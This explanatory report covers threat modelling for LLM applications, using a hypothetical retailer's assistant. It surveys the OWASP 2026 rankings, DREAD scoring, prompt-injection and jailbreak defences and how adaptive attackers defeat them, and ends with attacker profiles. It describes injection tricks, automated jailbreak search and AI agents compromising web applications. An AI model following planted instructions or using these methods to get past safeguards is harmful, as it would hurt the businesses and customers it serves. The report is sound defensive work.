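OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners. For this edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records contained enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort.

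The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. The result, with the 2025 positions from a comparison by Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, was:

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 |
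| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaching people who shouldn't have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Models with more tools, permissions or independence than they need | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from outside | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data that a model learns from or retrieves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of paid computing | 10 |
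| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or software rely on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and similar text | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search that selects text for the prompt | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software that uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

A risk can fall in OWASP's ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped five places because other risks became more urgent, even though OWASP widened the category.

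### Is prompt injection really first?

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. Its position therefore depends on how much weight the vote gets. Suppose voters and incidents each give a risk a score from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on incidents:

score = (1 − w) × vote + w × incidents

A modest change in the weights given to the vote and to incidents could change the ranking. In an invented example, prompt injection scores 1 in the vote and 0.1 on incidents, while another threat scores 0.7 on both. If incidents get a quarter of the weight, prompt injection leads by 0.775 to 0.7. If they get more than a third, the other threat leads.

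OWASP defends ranking prompt injection as the biggest risk by arguing that the incident count is misleadingly low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect". By this reasoning, the count would rise if companies stopped spending money on defences.

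Under-reporting probably contributes too. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use. If a customer talks the retailer's assistant into an improper refund, the retailer may not notice. If it does, it has no flaw in a shared product to report and has good reason to keep quiet. Some injections may also end up in other categories. As Respan explains, excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of what caused them, so a refund triggered by a planted review could also belong there.

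Alternatively, practitioners may overestimate the risk. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, points out that the vote reflects practitioners' worries, while the incidents reflect harm that has happened. Prompt injection is famous and easy to demonstrate, which may have won it votes. Some voters may also have a commercial interest in the result. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at a security company. The vote may still be right, but such interests are a reason to look for other evidence.

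The defence effect is hard to test with these data, because a high incident count would have justified first place and OWASP can attribute a low one to successful defence. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of private data, yet the vote and the incidents agree closely on that risk. Laws often require companies to report such leaks, which may explain part of the difference between the two risks. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any successful defence must come mainly from the software around the models.

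A simpler explanation for the low count may be that few capable people have tried. Kurakin and colleagues showed that a strong automated attacker can get planted instructions past models that seemed robust. Yet most of the instructions that Google and Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were crude, and very few were meant to steal anything. If skilled attackers have stayed away because the attacks aren't profitable, the count could rise quickly as costs fall, and last year's incidents would be a poor guide to that rise.

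To choose between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attempts failed and how many applications were exposed to them. The retailer has good reason to check for prompt injection, but without those figures it can't use the first-place ranking to tell how often to expect it.

Misinformation had the largest gap between its two rankings, near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security company, suggests that practitioners are still thinking of chatbots, where a wrong answer stays in the chat window. An agent can act on that wrong answer. Much misinformation involves no attacker, for example when the retailer's assistant invents a returns deadline. The OWASP list therefore mixes attacks with accidents and isn't a ranking of what attackers are likely to do.

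### Why excessive agency and unbounded consumption rose

Excessive agency made one of the two biggest climbs because it ranked high in both practitioners' ratings and the incident record. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's announcement of the list that the two sources agree most clearly on this risk. The main cause is a change in what companies build, which lets the same injection do more damage. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were chat interfaces or single-step tools, whereas by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access had become normal.

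The retailer's assistant could have excessive agency in three ways. It may have a tool it doesn't need, such as one for deleting orders. A tool may have too many permissions, so that it can send refunds to any account. Or the assistant may take high-stakes actions without a person's approval. None of these flaws depends on the attacker's skill, and an honest customer's ambiguous message could trigger the same mistake.

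Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and fix its own faults, so restricting it could make it less secure. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but letting a support assistant send money to strangers doesn't make it safer.

Unbounded consumption also rose by four places. OWASP used to treat it mainly as denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable. The new entry, as quoted by Invicti, emphasises that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations.

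The category is broad. OWASP's description also mentions stolen credentials, so it covers LLMjacking. According to Respan, the category has included copying models through repeated queries since 2025. Copying a model takes far more skill than running up a bill as a prank, so the retailer can learn little from a single rank about which kind of attacker to expect.

### The companion list for agents

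OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP intends the LLM list for applications that use a model as a component, and the agentic list for models that act through tools, remember earlier sessions and affect other systems.

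The retailer's assistant falls under both lists. A reply that reveals another customer's address belongs on the LLM list, while a false note about a manager's approval, saved in March and used for a refund in May, fits the agentic list better. OWASP advises teams to read the two lists together. Both are organised by what goes wrong, so a team that works through all twenty entries still has to identify who might cause each problem.

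### Scoring threats by the skill they require

DREAD also came from Microsoft, which later stopped using it because people scored the same threats too differently. Each threat gets a score from 0 to 10 for damage (D), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E), affected users (A) and discoverability (D′). The risk score is the average:

risk = (D + R + E + A + D′)/5

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) uses DREAD to score 50 attacks on models in schools and universities. Most of the attacks come from research published between 2020 and 2024. An attack scores 5 for exploitability if it needs specialised methods, 7.5 if it needs some experience, and 10 if it needs no skill or uses available tools.

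Zahid and colleagues rated four attacks as critical, each with a score of 9. Two were prompt injections, one hid banned words by splitting them up, and one weakened a model's restrictions over several messages. They rated another 32 attacks as high risk and 14 as medium. They say the scores are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones.

Rating likelihood by the skill an attack requires makes some sense, because more people can attempt an easy attack than a hard one, and a team can judge difficulty before it has any incident data. It also draws attention to plain-language attacks, which a team worried about expert hackers might overlook.

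But this version of DREAD counts skill more than once. Reproducibility depends on how many steps and how much inside knowledge an attack requires, and discoverability also depends on knowledge of the system. Zahid and colleagues describe the five criteria as independent, but their reproducibility and exploitability scores match for 33 of the 50 attacks. As a result, three of the five scores largely measure how easy an attack is, and only two measure its consequences.

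Averaging the scores can rank an easy, minor attack above a difficult, disastrous one. Inferring personal characteristics such as gender from a model's answers scored only 2.5 for damage but 10 in every other category, for an average of 8.5. Ransomware, which locks an institution's systems until it pays, scored 10 for damage and for affected users but averaged only 7.

Some of the individual scores are also doubtful. Zahid and colleagues write that planting a backdoor while fine-tuning a model takes "highly complex skills", but they give it 10 for exploitability, the score for attacks that need no skill. They give the multi-message jailbreak 10 for reproducibility, although their description of a 7.5 fits it at least as well. A 7.5 would have made it a high risk instead of a critical one.

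### When somebody packages the attack

A skill rating also goes out of date when somebody turns a difficult attack into a tool. Zahid and colleagues recognise this for ransomware, which criminals can rent as a finished service. They scored it assuming that attackers do the work themselves, and say that raising reproducibility to 10 would bring the total to 9.5. That change alone would bring it only to 8. Reaching 9.5 would also require raising the other two ease scores, for example exploitability to 10 and discoverability to 7.5.

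The same thing can happen to a jailbreak. Zahid and colleagues gave token-level jailbreaks, which exploit the way a model processes unusual pieces of text, a medium score of 5.5. They reasoned that the attacker needs detailed technical knowledge. The strings that Zou and colleagues found by automated search broadly fit this category. Now suppose somebody packages the search as a program that takes a forbidden request and returns a string to paste in. On the same scale, the scores for someone using the program would be:

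| Criterion | Attacker develops the jailbreak | Attacker uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5 | 5 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 5 | 10 |
| Affected users | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Discoverability | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 5.5 (medium) | 8.5 (high) |

The school's model and the harm from a successful attack are the same in both columns. A school that changed only the exploitability score would get 6.5, still a medium risk, and might wrongly conclude the program made little difference.

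The second column could also become outdated. If the developer trains the model to resist strings of this kind, the program stays just as easy to use but stops working. DREAD has no separate score for how often an attack succeeds, so a team could keep giving an old jailbreak a high score because anyone can copy it, long after new models start refusing it.

Zahid and colleagues rated indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to read, as needing some skill. However, Microsoft found free website plugins that already package this attack, and a shop owner can use them without any skill.

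### What to take from each framework

The retailer's team could start with STRIDE to look for possible harms at each trust boundary, then use ATLAS to find techniques that might cause them. The two OWASP lists can show whether the team has overlooked a whole category. They also provide risk names that auditors and suppliers will recognise, as long as the team records the edition, because "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

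DREAD's five criteria are useful discussion questions, but the team should keep the answers separate instead of averaging them. Leaking the address of one customer in hiding may matter more than causing a minor nuisance to thousands, and an average can hide this difference.

For each threat, the team then has to describe each likely attacker, including how many attempts they can make and how much they want to avoid being caught. It should record the skill needed to invent the attack separately from the skill needed to use it, along with the date and any ready-made tool or published example. It also needs to measure the attack's success rate on its own assistant over a stated number of attempts. The team should revise the entry as soon as a working method appears online, rather than at the next annual review.

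## Which defences work against which attackers?

Some defences stop an attacker outright, while others only raise the skill, money or number of attempts needed to succeed. The second kind may deter a customer who gives up after five messages, but a script running on a stolen key can keep trying. Most defences also sometimes hinder honest customers.

### Model training

Training works best against people who copy known attacks, because developers train their models on those attacks. An old jailbreak from a forum or a stock injection in a product review rarely works on the best recent models. The retailer gets this protection by choosing a well-trained model.

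Attack software that keeps trying still gets through. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, but only 66% when the attacker used its full budget. Training also helps less against a customer who uses a plausible story to get a refund, because granting refunds is part of the assistant's job.

The wrong kind of training against injections can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to ignore injections by imitating examples of safe behaviour. The share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%, probably because it had learned to give up whenever a document contained something that looked like an instruction.

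### Filters and false alarms

Filters, such as jailbreak detectors, check text entering or leaving the model. An up-to-date filter stops most popular jailbreaks, but how much it inconveniences honest customers depends on how rare attacks are.

Suppose the retailer's filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests, and one request in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest requests. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right. In general, if s is the share of requests that are attacks, t the share of attacks the filter catches and f the share of honest requests it flags, then

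share of alarms that are right = st / (st + (1 − s)f)

When attacks are this rare, false alarms matter much more than missed attacks. Catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 9%, while cutting false alarms to one in a thousand harmless inputs would raise it to 47%.

The same filter's alarms are far more reliable during an automated attack. If a script sends 50,000 attacks while honest customers send a million messages, the filter catches 45,000 attacks and wrongly flags 10,000 customer messages, so 82% of its alarms are correct.

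On a normal day, a retailer that closed an account at every alarm could shut out eleven honest customers for each attacker. Refusing one message and asking the customer to rephrase it does much less harm, though it also shows an attacker which wording to change.

Filters can be even more disruptive in agents. He et al. tested PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, on a small agent facing five fixed attacks. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 33% to 10%, but the share of users' tasks that the agent finished during the attacks also fell, from 44% to 26%. PromptGuard discards the whole suspicious document, including the information the user needed.

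### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence that training and filters only delay a capable attacker. Most of the 12 defences it covers had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, but those tests usually used a fixed list of attacks or a general search program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead tuned their attacks to each defence.

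The table shows results for seven defences on agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive attacker was a program that revised its injections for up to 800 attempts. Success rates are shares of scenarios, and the median excludes scenarios the program never broke.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Normal tasks completed |
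|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
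| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard did best against the adaptive attacker, but the agent completed about half as many normal tasks with it switched on. The two defences that only rearrange the prompt had almost no effect on normal use, but they did little to stop the attacker.

The other five defences also failed. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. Two defences against jailbreaks, Circuit Breakers and RPO, failed on 96–100% of harmful requests. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading a suspicious text. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but an attacking model learned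 to write texts that passed the check and still changed the model's task.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. Together, the participants broke all of them, while the program broke 69%. This comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people count as one attacker, while the program had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one beat the program, with 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

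Most individual attempts by people failed. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Much like most of the retailer's customers, participants didn't know that a defence might be present. But in the PromptGuard scenario, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of six models. The versions with and without a defence may have attracted different people or different amounts of effort, so these rates are a rough guide at best.

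The search program had advantages that a customer wouldn't have, such as access to a filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

### What later tests found

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for the small model Qwen3-4B. The highest success rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON, did badly against adaptive ones.

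Agents that browse the web have had less testing of this kind. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against an attacker who designs a pop-up and the page behind it, then has ten rounds to adjust them to each defence. The visible instructions look harmless and conceal the attacker's aim, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands may find little.

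### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers often use a program to attack the model, collect the injections that work, and train the model to resist them. The program that finds the most attacks might produce the safest model.

He and colleagues tested this with two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33% and found 4,282. The team trained separate copies of the model on each program's injections, then tested the copies against three new attacks, including two that adapted. They repeated the experiment with a second model and a second training method.

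The table gives the success rate of whichever new attack worked best:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% |

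The larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the top row shows a big difference. With only 40 test tasks, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the other gaps amount to one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports the top row as 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The team also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model, so the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail.

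He and colleagues think the attacks repeated a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that the program could satisfy this measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

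To check this, the team had language models sort the injections by technique and score how well the techniques found so far explained attacks from another source. The score stopped improving early for both programs. This helps explain why neither collection gave full protection, but it explains less clearly why PISmith's collection protected less well. The team calls the lack of variety a likely cause but doesn't claim it is the only one.

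Their own program, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new techniques. If e is a score from 0 to 1 for how completely known techniques explain an attack, then

extra reward = 1 − e if the attack works, and 0 if it fails

A reworded old trick therefore gets almost no extra credit. This program found 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. A large collection does no harm if it is varied, and models trained on this program's collections had the lowest worst-case rates in all four set-ups (2.5–20%).

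PIPETTE also trains the model to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. After this training, adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against each of three models. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. However, the attackers used a model with only four billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably have succeeded more often.

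### Red teaming and repairs

A red team's count of successful attacks is not very informative unless the team also reports how different the attacks were. *AutoPI* (2026) treats the variety of techniques as a result alongside the success rate. According to the paper, Google's red-teaming software for Gemini 4 also rewards new techniques, but Google hasn't published how many techniques it covers.

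Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand and to give human testers full details of it. They also warn against trusting an automatic score, because in one experiment the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing about the defence. The retailer's testers should therefore check whether a refund was actually paid. They should also measure how many honest requests the assistant still completes, because a defence that refuses every request would otherwise appear perfect.

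A successful test is more useful if it shows what to fix. Mao and colleagues used the explanations behind their attacks on coding agents to write one repair for each kind of weakness. Some repairs checked authorisation before a sensitive action, and others checked the combined effect of several steps before the agent carried them out.

In tests by Mao and colleagues, the repairs together cut the success rate on one set of attacks from about 76% to 35%, while the best general filter tested left it at about 49%. The repairs worked less well against attacks that used fictional stories or faked signs of trustworthiness. The tests replayed existing attacks and didn't let the attacker adapt to the repairs, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more than 35% of the time.

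### Rate limits and account costs

Rate limits cap how many messages a customer can send in a given period. They are the most direct defence against someone who floods the assistant to run up the bill, and they make a slow search program slower. They work well with a filter. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with the PIGuard filter. If the retailer closed accounts after 15 failed attempts, an attacker could often finish the shorter search on one account but would need at least four accounts for the longer one.

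If each account costs money, an attacker has to pay for those extra accounts. That may make refund theft unprofitable, but it doesn't affect attackers who never reach the limit, such as a prankster who sends one copied message from one account, a rival seller who posts a single review, or an attacker who has done all the practising on a downloaded model.

Limits on messages per account or internet address can inconvenience honest customers, because someone with a complicated problem may send thirty messages in an hour and a whole office may share one address. If the retailer requires a phone number for each account, it will also turn away some people who don't want to give one.

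### Limited permissions

Unlike training and filters, permissions don't require the model or the software around it to recognise an attack. Suppose the retailer's refund service pays only for goods the warehouse has received, to the original payment method, and up to a fixed total per customer. A skilled attacker may convince the assistant that an exception is justified, but the service will still reject the payment.

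For a forbidden action, the chance of harm is

P(harm) = P(model deceived) × P(action goes through, given that the model was deceived)

Skill, persistence and better attacking models all raise the first factor, but they make no difference if the second is zero. In practice the second is rarely exactly zero, since the code may contain mistakes or the attacker may have stolen a customer's account. Those are ordinary security problems, which engineers can fix without making the model harder to fool.

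*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that ordinary code can stop an automated attacker from extracting secrets by checking each reply before the user sees it. The attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. The code check was the only defence that worked, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. It suits passwords and other text that an engineer can specify in advance. It would be harder to write code that recognises every improper promise an assistant might make.

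Another way to limit what a deceived agent can do is to fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. In CaMeL, for example, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the plan needs. A planted instruction to send money can't add a payment to a plan that has none. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

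A fixed plan protects honest users from third parties, but it doesn't protect the retailer from a dishonest customer. The plan is based on the customer's request, so a request for an improper refund produces a plan to pay one. The refund service still has to check whether the refund is due. A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee that the information the assistant reads is true. If a rival seller's review falsely calls a kettle noisy, the assistant can follow its plan exactly and still mislead the customer.

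Limited permissions hinder an agent most when a task depends on what it finds along the way. A customer might ask the assistant to read a courier's email and do whatever it requires to release a parcel. The agent can't make a safe plan until it has read the email. In tests by He and colleagues, an agent using CaMeL completed 58% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% without it, and 37% of tasks during attacks, compared with 44%. With a second model, CaMeL did not reduce the completion rate on ordinary tasks. Strict refund rules can also hinder legitimate requests, because a customer whose original card has been cancelled will need an employee.

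It is less certain how well these systems withstand an attacker who studies them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) called this an open question. It set out a test in which the attacker knows the exact rules and tries, for example, to forge the labels that mark where data came from. A rule that trusts forged labels could fail even if the code enforcing it works as intended.

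Permissions also don't prevent harm from text alone. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions needs no tool, so the retailer has to rely on training and filters to prevent it.

### Human approval and monitoring

An employee who approves each large refund can stop attacks that the refund service's rules don't cover. This works against scripts as well as people, because the employee can look up the order before approving the payment. But checking 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours of work, so the retailer would probably require approval only above a certain amount. Thieves would then request refunds below that amount to avoid the check.

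Attackers can also try to deceive the employee. The June 2026 test includes planted text meant to win a person's approval, and it counts approval requests to measure both inconvenience and exposure to such attacks. An employee who sees hundreds of legitimate requests for every malicious one may stop reading carefully. The approval screen should show the original order and the customer's own words, because an attacker may have influenced the assistant's summary.

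Monitoring can prevent repeats of an attack, though it doesn't prevent the first successful one. The same story about a broken kettle stands out when it comes from ten accounts, even if each conversation looks normal. Monitoring therefore works well against scripts and tricks that customers copy from one another, but poorly against a careful person who cheats once. It also takes staff time and reduces honest customers' privacy, because the retailer has to store and examine their conversations.

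### Identifying an attacking model

When the attacker is an AI agent, a defender may be able to identify the model it runs on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers that withhold fake passwords until a visitor supplies certain information. One decoy requires the name of the visitor's model, then routine paperwork such as a log entry and a risk assessment. The agent provides these to get the passwords, so the method needs no prompt injection.

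The software takes the first believable model name it receives. If it receives none, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. On two decoys, it picked the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of attacks. A separate decoy correctly identified the harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses, for example by delaying a reply and timing how long the agent waited before giving up.

An attacker can defeat most of this by telling the agent to lie. In a test with six models, that instruction cut the accuracy of the combined method from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from writing style alone fell only from 81% to 77%. But those six models may have been unusually easy to recognise. Across all 15 models, writing style alone gave the right answer only 36–54% of the time, depending on the decoy and the test.

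Knowing which model an attacker uses can help a defender track attackers' tools and test defences against them. It doesn't stop the attack or reveal who is behind it, since many people use the same models. The method for identifying the model works on agents that break into servers, so the retailer could use it on a decoy gateway but not directly in its chat window.

### Misleading an attacking model

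Automated attackers need feedback on which attempts worked, and a standard refusal clearly marks a failure. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes replacing refusals with harmless replies that look like successes. The attacker's judge, the model that scores each reply, then counts many failed attempts as successes.

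A simplified version of their mathematics shows the effect. Let b be the share of harmful replies that slip past the filter, and m the chance that the judge mistakes a misleading reply for a real success. If the judge makes no other errors, the share of its reported successes that are real is

η = b / (b + (1 − b)m)

If the defence replies with plain refusals, the judge mistakes none of them for successes, so every reported success is real. If it sends misleading replies instead, the filter misses 10% of harmful replies, and the judge marks half of the misleading ones as successes, only 18% of reported successes are real. The attacker then has to check the results by hand, and checking five gives a 63% chance of finding at least one real success. Sending more messages doesn't improve those odds, because it produces more false successes along with the real ones.

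In jailbreak tests, the method cut the estimated upper limit on attackers' success by up to a factor of 100. It also almost eliminated confirmed successes by three published attack programs, some of which stopped early because they had classified failed attempts as successes.

The method depends on attackers finding it hard to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude attackers who can easily check every attempt, so their method isn't meant for a refund thief, who only has to look at a bank balance. It could also mislead honest customers, who might not realise they needed to ask again. With the filter in the earlier example, about eleven of them would receive a misleading reply for every attacker who did.

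Another approach lets the attack continue somewhere harmless. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted fake pages and passwords in web applications with known security flaws. Once a visitor used one of these decoys or sent an obvious attack, the software moved them to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and five with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals have used, compromised 20 without it and none with it, although nine of its 40 runs with the defence weren't valid.

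In about half of its runs against the defence, ARTEX broke into the copy while the real application stayed intact. The real application still had the flaw, so an attacker who reached it before taking any bait could get in. An attacker who changed identity would also start again on the real application, which gives the retailer another reason to make new accounts hard to create.

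## How should a threat model cover this range of attackers?

Security engineers have often described attackers by their level of skill, using it as shorthand for several things, including what attackers knew, what tools they had and how many attempts they could make. This was reasonable while these usually went together, but they no longer do. The retailer's assistant may face a customer with no technical skill and a persuasive story, or a beginner running software that can hold thousands of conversations.

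### What "skill" used to include

*Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes 22 types of attacker that Intel used in its risk assessments. The library rated resources and skill separately but linked them, so an attacker with the resources of a company or a government had to have the highest skill level. Zahid and colleagues still combine specialised methods, inside knowledge and ease of attack in a single "sophistication" level.

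Other writers treat these properties separately. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, lists skill, access, risk aversion and money as separate ways in which attackers differ. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a standard vocabulary for describing attackers, separates skill from resources because a brilliant attacker may have very little money and a crime ring may back a near-beginner.

Recent data support separating them. Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise concludes that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it is. This evidence is indirect,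 because most of these people were attacking ordinary computer systems rather than LLM applications. The risk score is also Anthropic's own.

A test by Nakash and colleagues is more relevant to the retailer. In 20 scenarios, simulated customers tried to get an airline's support agent, running on GPT-4o, to break its rules. Customers with no strategy succeeded 42.5% of the time with one attempt and 57.5% with three. Customers who had studied the policy and planned around it succeeded 70% of the time with one attempt, so on that old model, that preparation helped more than two extra attempts.

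A profile should therefore record six things:

| Dimension | What the retailer writes down |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the attacker understands about models and about the returns policy, and whether they can invent an attack or only copy one |
| Tools | The software and models they can use |
| Access | Where they can place text, and which machines they can reach |
| Attempt budget | How many tries they get before money, time or bans stop them |
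| Motive | What they want, and how much it is worth to them |
| Aversion to being caught | What they would lose if the retailer identified them |

Intel's library had no entry for motive until *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) added one, because motive made a significant difference to defence planning. For the retailer, a refund thief stops when the fraud no longer makes money, but a prankster may continue.

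### Five attacker profiles

With only three levels for each dimension, there would be 3⁶ = 729 possible attackers. Casey reports that assessments covering dozens of combinations of money and skill took days or weeks longer than necessary. Five profiles are enough for most LLM applications:

| Profile | Knowledge | Tools | Access | Attempt budget | Motive | Aversion to being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
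| Casual user | Plain language, the published policy, perhaps a copied trick | None | Chat window | 1–20 messages | A refund, a forbidden answer or a joke | High for a customer using their own name, low for a prankster |
| Interested third party | Their own trade and its customers | Perhaps a plugin | Reviews, web pages, emails | A few posts, which the assistant may read many times | Sales or a better ranking | High, because they have a business to protect |
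| Scanner operator | How to run a finished tool | Scanners, lists of default passwords | Anything exposed to the internet | Almost unlimited, with few requests per target | Computing to use or resell | Low, since they can change addresses |
| Person directing an AI attacker | What they want, and possibly little else | An attack agent on a rented, downloaded or stolen model | Chat window, through many accounts | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Usually money | Low, while new accounts are cheap |
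| Expert | How models and the software around them fail | Their own, plus models to practise on | Any of the above | Few that the retailer sees, many in private | One valuable target, a bug bounty or research | Varies |

Other attackers are worse than the expert in some columns. Someone with a script may send the retailer far more messages, and a seller with an established account may find it easier to get a review published.

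One person can also fit several profiles. Natanzi and Tang note that an attacker may start as an ordinary user, then plant text on a public page and wait for an application to retrieve it. Casey advises teams to choose attacker profiles by their attributes before looking at the profile names, because people have preconceptions about the names. For example, a team that hears "casual user" may picture somebody harmless.

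### Building the model for the retailer

The retailer can begin with its assets, as Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, does. They include refund money, customer data, honest recommendations, the company's reputation and the budget for computing. The team then lists the entry points and asks which profiles can reach each one and what route they would take. For each route it estimates the number of attempts and the worst consequence. The figures below are invented, for a retailer with about a million users:

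| Threat | Asset | Entry point | Profile and route | Likely attempts a month | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | Refund money | Chat window | Casual user with a plausible story | 1,000 conversations | $100 each time, and many more if the story spreads |
| Scripted refunds | Refund money | Chat window | Person directing an AI attacker through many accounts | None in most months, 50,000 in a bad one | Thousands of refunds before anyone notices |
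| Planted review | Honest recommendations | Review form | Interested third party who addresses a sentence to the assistant | 10 posts, which the assistant reads 5,000 times | Misled customers, or payments if the model can issue refunds while reading |
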